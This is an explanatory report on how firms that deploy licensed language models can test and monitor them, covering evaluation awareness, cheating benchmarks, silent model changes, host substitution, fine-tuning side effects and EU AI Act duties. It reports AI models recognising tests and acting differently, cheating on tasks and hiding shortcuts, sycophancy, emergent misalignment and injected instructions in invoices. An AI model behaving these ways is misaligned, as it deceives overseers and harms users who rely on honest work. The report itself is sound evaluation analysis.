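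OpenAI's study left out conversations with attached files and all conversations from its API and its product for large companies. It therefore doesn't cover cases such as a claim submitted with photographs and an invoice, and a deployer that wants a forecast for those cases has to make its own. Even a very large sample would probably miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

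### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability by having a model sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a similar task, it classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

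Other models have done worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models beat chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. But models also sometimes mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so in 10% to 15% of audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

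The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model carried out an instruction even though its reasoning included the points that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct.

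Experiments that change a model's reasoning directly are better evidence, but their results differ. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar changes affected how often models acted covertly.

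A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Nayan and colleagues presented requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points, and in some cases compliance with harmful requests rose by as much as 30 points. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests one explanation. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability rather than of its limits.

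A tester with white-box access can check whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with that suspicion. With some of these features suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. An API customer can't run this check, and reading the model's reasoning is a poor substitute. What a model learns about tests in training may make it behave more safely in them without any sign in its reasoning.

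Deployers have one advantage over specialist testers because they can test a model on their own ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that models may inevitably recognise some tests, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do. The insurer mostly handles routine claims, such as those for flooded kitchens. It can send old claims through its real system, with the usual prompt and file formats, or run the assistant alongside its adjusters for a month without acting on the recommendations. A model would have little reason to treat either as a test. The insurer would still have to stage the rare and dangerous cases.

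Testing with old claims carries a different risk: if the policy database still contains the original decisions, the assistant could get excellent results by looking them up instead of assessing the claims. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for such shortcuts tried to take them at least some of the time. The models often didn't mention the shortcut in their reasoning, and when AISI asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A deployer therefore has to check what the assistant opened and did.

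### What a public score can tell a buyer

Testing has become much easier for firms without specialists. AISI gives away Inspect, a program for running tests, and a deployer can use one model to write test conversations and another to grade the results. Automated testing can also find faults that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues showed that an automated audit would have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

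A buyer can also compare models without running any tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Among 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

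Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A difference this large is useful to a buyer, and it shows that a provider's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat. Smaller differences are less informative because the measured rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

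A buyer also has to pick the right benchmark. The insurer worries about instructions hidden in invoices, and the tracker tests resistance to such attacks separately, with a different ranking. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones, and several also ranked among the worst for cheating. So an insurer that chooses an open-weight model because it can inspect the model's internals may get one with more faults.

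It is much less certain whether a score predicts behaviour in the insurer's own product. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about more serious work. This has some support, because Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. The evidence gives the insurer a reason to avoid the worst models, but no way to estimate how often its assistant will go wrong.

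Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier Astra model that its ability at chess was under evaluation. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that instructed the model to rely on its own thinking, and the model used the program in none of five attempts. The experiment was very small, but a deployer's system prompt could plausibly change a model's behaviour just as much.

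The other software around a model also affects how it behaves. Newsroom America summarises a study in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. A single agent's score would not predict how several agents behave when an insurer has them work together.

Providers' published tests have similar limits, partly because many serve another purpose. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said its tests covered difficult or high-stakes simulated situations rather than ordinary use, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Public scores are therefore best for ruling models out. The insurer still has to test the remaining models on its own claims.

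### How product teams choose a model

There is little public evidence on whether product teams test the models they license. National surveys cover hospitals' prediction models, but no comparable survey covers the many software companies that build on language models.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day discussion in September 2025 among 10 practitioners from eight companies that work on software security. They found it hard to choose outside models they could trust. They often relied on agreements between companies and on internal checks, and they also considered where the data would be stored, whether the model met the rules, and whether the lawyers approved. A model could satisfy most of these criteria and still give dangerous advice. The summary doesn't describe the internal checks, so they may have included serious safety tests.

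The same group said that developers chose most of their companies' ordinary software components, and that security staff usually stepped in only after a scanning tool had found a problem in a component already in use. If teams treat models the same way, they will find many faults only after customers do. Scanners also can't search a language model for known faults as reliably as they can search a list of software packages.

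Ten people who agreed to attend a meeting about security can't represent the industry, and they are probably more careful than most. Rahman and colleagues also report that participants wanted a large platform such as Google or GitHub to publish sets of open-source components it had already checked, so that smaller teams would have less to evaluate.

### Hiring an assessor

A deployer without specialists can pay an outside assessor to test a model. A good assessor has seen many models fail, knows current attacks and can calculate how many conversations a test needs. An assessor that works for several insurers can also spread the cost of developing the tests among them.

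An assessor hired by the deployer normally gets only the deployer's access. Casper and colleagues describe ways to provide more access without leaking the model, such as a special API, a secure room at the provider's offices and strict confidentiality contracts. They also argue that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. Even AISI, a government body, lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating.

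Skilled assessors can also fail to reach a conclusion. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result on what a model can do, to check that cheating has not inflated the score, but it warns that pressure to move quickly may make such checks difficult. It says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Declining was honest, but a deployer with a launch date might prefer a less scrupulous assessor.

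The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A deployer that writes its own contract with an assessor can also define the assessment too narrowly. If the insurer asks the assessor to check only for offensive language, the assistant may get a favourable report even if it approves fraudulent invoices.

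A hired assessor can therefore do much of the technical work, but the deployer still needs some skill of its own. Someone at the insurer has to define what counts as a harmful answer, supply realistic claims, and decide whether one harmful answer in 1,000 is acceptable. That person also has to notice when 3,000 test conversations are variations on 100 scenarios, but doesn't need to know how to attack a model.

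The insurer can also check the assessor's work by planting faults in a test copy of the assistant before the assessment begins. It could change its own system prompt so that the copy approves any claim that names a certain plumber, and connect the copy to a database with a few wrong policy limits. If the assessor misses most of these faults, it has probably missed real ones too.

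## Models that change after a deployer has approved them

An insurer that tests its claims assistant on 3,000 conversations learns how one version of a model behaves with one prompt and one set of connected systems. After the insurer approves the assistant, the provider may update or withdraw the model, and a hosting company may run a different one. The insurer may also train the model further, rewrite the prompt or connect another database.

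### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably encouraged flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Reed and colleagues warned about combinations of harmless decisions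 made by several companies, but here one company made all the decisions and still missed the risk.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. But none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

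By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the updated model. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT, not the API, so it matters most for firms whose staff used ChatGPT at work. Such a firm could have noticed the change if it regularly ran a test in which agreeing with the user is the wrong answer. Suppose an insurer keeps 200 messages in which a customer insists on something false about a policy. If the model used to agree with 10 of them and now agrees with 30, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about 1 in 1,000 tests. But the faulty version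 was in use for only about four days, so a weekly test might have missed it. Customer satisfaction scores would not have helped, since they might well have gone up.

### Whether a host serves the advertised model

A deployer that gets an open-weight model through a hosting company may not get the model advertised. The host may compress the weights to save computing power, train them further or substitute a cheaper model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from 31 endpoints (the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests), each offering one of four Llama models from Meta. In the summer of 2024, the answers from 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights, though this does not necessarily mean they were worse.

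*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from 10 companies over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which a deployer might have chosen for their stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

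This kind of monitoring can be very cheap. Hourly checks using the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method uses short inputs for which two next words are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model can alter the answer. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model twice the size. A customer that read the notice would have known about the switch, but its software would have kept running as before.

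A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test that scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at the word in position t (the negative logarithm of the probability the advertised model gives it), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that position under the model's probabilities. If the advertised model wrote the answer, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 3 about once in 740 answers, or about 0.3 times in 200 answers. Several scores above 3 among 200 answers suggest that another model wrote some of them.

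The test has to allow for honest hosts using different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then sets its alarm threshold high enough to allow for a range of legitimate settings. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it, even with 400 answers.

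The researchers created these mixtures themselves, so the study doesn't show how often hosts cheat. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so a deployer can't use it on a closed model such as Claude.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three of these services. Eleven failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded established cloud companies, so its figures don't apply to them. But a deployer that buys from a small vendor may not know where the vendor gets its model.

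### Fixed versions

Providers of closed models usually let API customers choose a fixed version. Anthropic, for example, says that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. But the software that runs the model can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a fixed version of Claude began to refuse two questions about veterinary care that it had previously answered. One measure of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single score could have hidden the change. The researchers tried to recover the earlier behaviour by requesting the maximum reasoning effort, but the model then reasoned before every answer, compared with 59% of answers in June. A fixed model name therefore doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, though it is better evidence that a product is the same than the part number General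 Motors kept for its new ignition switch.

A deployer can easily mistake random variation for a change in the model, however. In a small trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the provider's systems, but a single failure is weak evidence of one. A deployer needs to repeat each test several times when it approves a model, so that it knows how much the results normally vary.

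### Retirement dates

Fixed versions are also eventually retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates on which the company has retired its models or plans to. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. The company emails API customers that still use the model, but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the dates themselves.

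The notice period leaves a firm that tests carefully little time to fix any faults and test again. If one person at the insurer needs 250 hours to read 3,000 test conversations, the reading takes more than six working weeks, and the notice period is less than nine.

Customers of an intermediary may get even less notice. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Opus 4.6 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 September. Anthropic itself plans to keep that model until at least February 2027.

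A replacement model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its capability. In the *Test Before You Deploy* trial, some Claude versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data that other software would not expect. *AI Assurance* (2026) explains why one change of model can require several tests. A single customer question may pass through separate model calls that check it for safety, classify it, rewrite it as a search, answer it and format the answer. A new model may interpret the prompt for any of these steps differently.

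Deployers may also have to change their tests. Testers often set a low temperature to make answers more repeatable, but Anthropic's newer models accepted only the default value, and the company then removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API.

The insurer can save time by running the old and new models on the same claims and reading only the cases where their recommendations differ. If they disagree on 3% of 3,000 claims, staff have 90 cases to read. This comparison shows how the new model would change the recommendations, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make. The insurer also has to run it while the old model is still available, unless it has saved the old model's answers.

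### Requests that another model answers

Even when a deployer has chosen a version, a different model may answer some requests. Anthropic checks every request to its Claude Fable models with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the areas they cover as offensive hacking techniques, much of advanced biology and a narrow set of AI development tasks. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers it by default and the user sees a notice.

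API customers have to set up this switch themselves. If they don't, a refusal reaches them as a normal response, not an error, with a field that identifies it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. An insurer whose software ignores that field might record an empty answer as a completed assessment.

The classifiers also check files and search results, so they can be triggered even if the customer types nothing suspicious. Toxicology is one of the restricted subjects, and a claim for illness caused by mould might include a toxicologist's report. The insurer should therefore test Fable with such documents, test the Opus model that would take over, and repeat those tests when the classifiers change. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platform on 6 August 2026, with the cloud platforms to follow, so for a time the same model could treat the same request differently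 depending on where the customer had bought access.

These switches are at least visible. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also limited the model's help with advanced AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. A customer who read the disclosure would have known that some answers were deliberately worse, but not which ones. A random test of 3,000 requests would have contained about one affected request. After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. An insurer's claims would hardly ever have been affected, but the episode shows that a provider can make a small category of answers worse, and that customers have almost no chance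 of discovering this by themselves.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, supplied to a small group of organisations for cybersecurity work. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

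The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this justified a withdrawal, and later reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

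Deployers could not get the model back, but they could switch to another. Anthropic's other models still worked. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to Copilot on the day of its release, and it suspended the model and pointed customers to the remaining Claude models. The disruption was probably limited because few firms could have come to depend on the model in three days. If it had been in use for a year, firms would have needed a replacement they had already tested. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but that promise did not protect deployers against a government order.

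A backup from a different provider would protect a deployer better than an older model from the same one, but not completely, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A deployer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever happens to the provider's service, but the open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests were much easier to attack. For the insurer, the most practical backup may be a tested older model that only drafts recommendations, with human adjusters making every decision until the usual model returns.

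An individual customer can lose access too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

When Fable 5 returned in July, it included a classifier that Anthropic had added since customers tested the model in June. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also caused harmless coding and debugging requests to be flagged more often. A software company that had approved Fable 5 on 10 June therefore needed to check it again.

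### Fine-tuning by the deployer

Many deployers also change the model themselves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as past claims and staff decisions on them. They do this to improve the model at one task, but the training can also change how it behaves on others.

Early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on ordinary data, including Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions and answers. After this training, the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, and from under 6% to over 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are long out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but the study showed that a firm can weaken a model's safeguards without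 intending to.

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it a small set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave clearly harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

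The effect largely disappeared when the training examples showed a user asking for the same flawed code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from the deception, not just from the code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later got rates of up to 40% by training smaller models on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

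Few firms would choose training data as consistently bad as the data in these experiments. But if the insurer's adjusters had often refused valid claims with misleading explanations, an assistant trained on their decisions would probably copy the refusals, and it might become less honest in other conversations too. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiments, because the insurer's files would also contain many honest decisions. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

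Testing only the task the model was trained on would miss such side effects. GPT-4o wrote flawed code in one kind of conversation and gave hostile answers in another. An insurer that measures only how well its assistant assesses claims would see an improvement. The insurer needs to repeat its general safety tests after fine-tuning, because the provider's published results are for the model before it was changed. If the changes are large enough, the insurer may itself become a provider under the EU's AI Act.

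### Prompts, retrieval, filters and tools

Deployers more often leave the model's weights alone and instead edit the system prompt, add retrieval (software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input), install filters or connect tools, such as a payment system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" for the way each component affects the ones that follow.

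One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The retrieval system adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies all this as a crisis, which brings in the company's crisis plan. The language model then writes a crisis response, and the company files a formal report on someone who was having a bad day, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

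The insurer's assistant could fail in the same way. Say a customer claims in July for a flood in March, when the policy still covered floods. A privacy filter removes dates because they could help identify people. Following its prompt, the model treats undated claims as recent. The retrieval system therefore supplies the current policy, which excludes floods, and the assistant refuses a valid claim. The filter would pass a privacy test, and the model would have correctly applied the policy it was given.

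Neumann and Singh argue that current testing tends to miss these failures. Tests of a model, or of a single component such as a filter, leave out the rest of the system. Tests of the finished application may show that something went wrong, but often don't show which combination of components caused it. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm. The argument is still convincing, because the problem can arise with ordinary components.

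Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If the insurer has an old and a new version of each of five components, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible set-ups, and testing each with 3,000 conversations would take 96,000. Software engineers often test only pairs of components instead. Six well-chosen set-ups would cover every combination of versions for any two components. That would catch many conflicts, but it could miss the refused flood claim, which happens only when the filter, the prompt and the retrieval system act together.

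### Audits of the whole system

Since the 1960s, aircraft makers have checked how components work together. Davis and colleagues say the auditors who do this must be independent, follow a standard and traceable process, and test the whole system for system faults. To find out whether AI has similar audits, they screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found 58 that examined integration.

Most of those 58 documents propose a method, and only about a third apply one. Only 29% concern general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Some describe a test of the model as a test of the system. Few cover issues specific to integration: six assess whether components are compatible, five whether anything is missing, and four who has the authority to act on a problem. The search ended in November 2024, so the review leaves out two years in which firms adopted language models very quickly, and it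 is better evidence that the field started late than of what auditors do now.

Davis and colleagues distinguish between audits of the parts within one AI system, audits of a system in its surroundings, and audits of several AI systems together. An audit of a foundation model inside a deployer's product belongs to the last group. Model providers can assess the risks of their own models, but the firms that build on them often have too little information about those models and have to assess the risks indirectly. None of the audits in this group checked for completeness, probably because the auditors lacked access.

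### Who understands how the parts work together

The deployer should be strong in architectural knowledge, which here means knowing how the filter, the prompt and the model affect one another. The insurer chose the database and wrote the rules for payments, and no provider will know that the insurer's privacy filter deletes dates. General Motors had the same advantage with its ignition switch.

But a carmaker decides how all the parts of its car fit together, whereas the provider controls part of an AI product's architecture. The insurer's results depend on the provider's own system prompt, its classifiers, its rules for switching models and the software that runs the models. The insurer can't inspect most of these, and the provider can change them without changing the model's name. The provider can't see the insurer's database or what happens to a customer after a refusal. Neumann and Singh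 are therefore right that usually no single company has complete information.

The deployer is still in the better position, because it can run the whole product and the provider can't. It can learn a lot from doing so if it keeps proper records. For each claim, the insurer could save the documents the assistant retrieved, the prompt and filter versions, the name of the model that answered, and any refusal. When an error appears, staff can rerun the claim several times, changing one component at a time. In the flood claim, restoring the dates would make the wrong refusal disappear, so staff would find the cause without seeing inside the model. If the error persists after staff restore the approved versions of all the insurer's own components, and the approved set-up used to handle the same claim correctly, the cause is probably on the provider's side. The insurer still can't fix it, but it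 can send the provider a claim that the assistant handled correctly in May and got wrong in June.

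## The EU AI Act's rules on what providers must tell deployers

A provider's contract may not require it to explain why its model handled a claim correctly in May and wrongly in June. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does require companies that supply large models to describe them to the firms that build on them. Those firms and their customers also have duties under the Act, but most of these will not apply until December 2027.

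### Who counts as a provider

The Act defines six main kinds of actor, according to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025). A licensed model mainly involves two of them, providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, also distinguishes providers of models from providers of systems:

- A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a foundation model, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.
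- A system provider develops a finished tool, such as a claims assistant, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. If it builds the tool on a model, the Act also calls it a "downstream provider".
- A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

An insurer that buys a finished claims assistant is therefore a deployer. If it builds one from a licensed model, it is also a system provider, even if only its own staff use the assistant.

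Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A firm that makes recruitment software would therefore have many duties, while the insurer would have few because handling home-insurance claims is not on the list.

### What a model provider must disclose

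The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to write documentation for firms that intend to build on its model, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a model provider must give. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence, architecture and number of parameters. It must also explain how to connect the model to other software, which inputs the model accepts and how long they can be. It must describe the data it used for training, testing and validation, including the type and origin of the data and how it selected and prepared them.

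The list does not include test results, known failures or evidence of bias, whereas the American label for health software had to cover known risks and validation results. Model providers must record their evaluation results in a separate document, which regulators can request. The main regulator is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can find out how often a model failed a test, but a firm that sells a product built on the model has no clear right to the same figure. The firm could argue that it needs the figure to have a good understanding of the model's limitations, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

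In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) counts a model as the same model whatever the provider does to it after the main training run starts, so the provider must update the documentation as the model changes. But Annex XII doesn't require the provider to announce an update in advance or list the changes in the model's behaviour, so it would not have guaranteed customers a warning about a change like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

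Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A firm that chooses a smaller open model may get the weights but none of the documentation.

Model providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national regulators or downstream firms. Signatories also promise to answer downstream firms' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This goes beyond Annex XII, because a firm can ask about a particular failure. But the firm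 has to know enough to ask, and the provider can still protect confidential information.

### When a firm takes over a provider's duties

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not develop. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become the provider of a recruitment system, even if it only wrote a prompt.

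The original provider must then give the new one enough documentation to check compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to specify this.

A different rule covers firms that build a high-risk system from parts. The firm and its supplier must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act.

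In July 2026, an amending law known as the digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strengthened both rules. It added AI models to the components that require a written agreement and specified the help that an original provider owes. It also made breaches of either rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported that lawmakers wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how the rule will work for open models, since a company that publishes a model's weights may never learn who has built a recruitment tool on them.

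A firm that changes the model itself can also become a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A firm may not know that figure, because Annex XII doesn't list it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

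Hardly any deployer will come close. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 CVs of 500 tokens each. That takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around 1,600 times less than even the lower threshold.

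The Commission set the threshold high so that firms could adapt models without taking on a model provider's duties. A firm that exceeds it has to document only its own changes. But the threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with flawed code showed. A firm that accidentally damaged a high-risk system in this way would still be responsible for it. For most other systems, the Act would not require the firm to look for such side effects.

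### What deployers must do

Employers that use a recruitment tool are deployers under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the data that go into the system, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants they are using it. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform its provider and the regulator.

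Article 26 does not require deployers to test the system before they use it. By contrast, American bank supervisors told banks in 2011 to validate the models they bought. An employer can comply with the Act by following the provider's instructions and watching for problems, even if it could never have judged the tool itself. These duties are realistic for a small company that hires ten people a year. But a person who oversees a tool that ranks applicants will probably see the candidates at the top and never read the good applications at the bottom, so monitoring may miss the most important errors.

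The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A recruitment tool built on a licensed model

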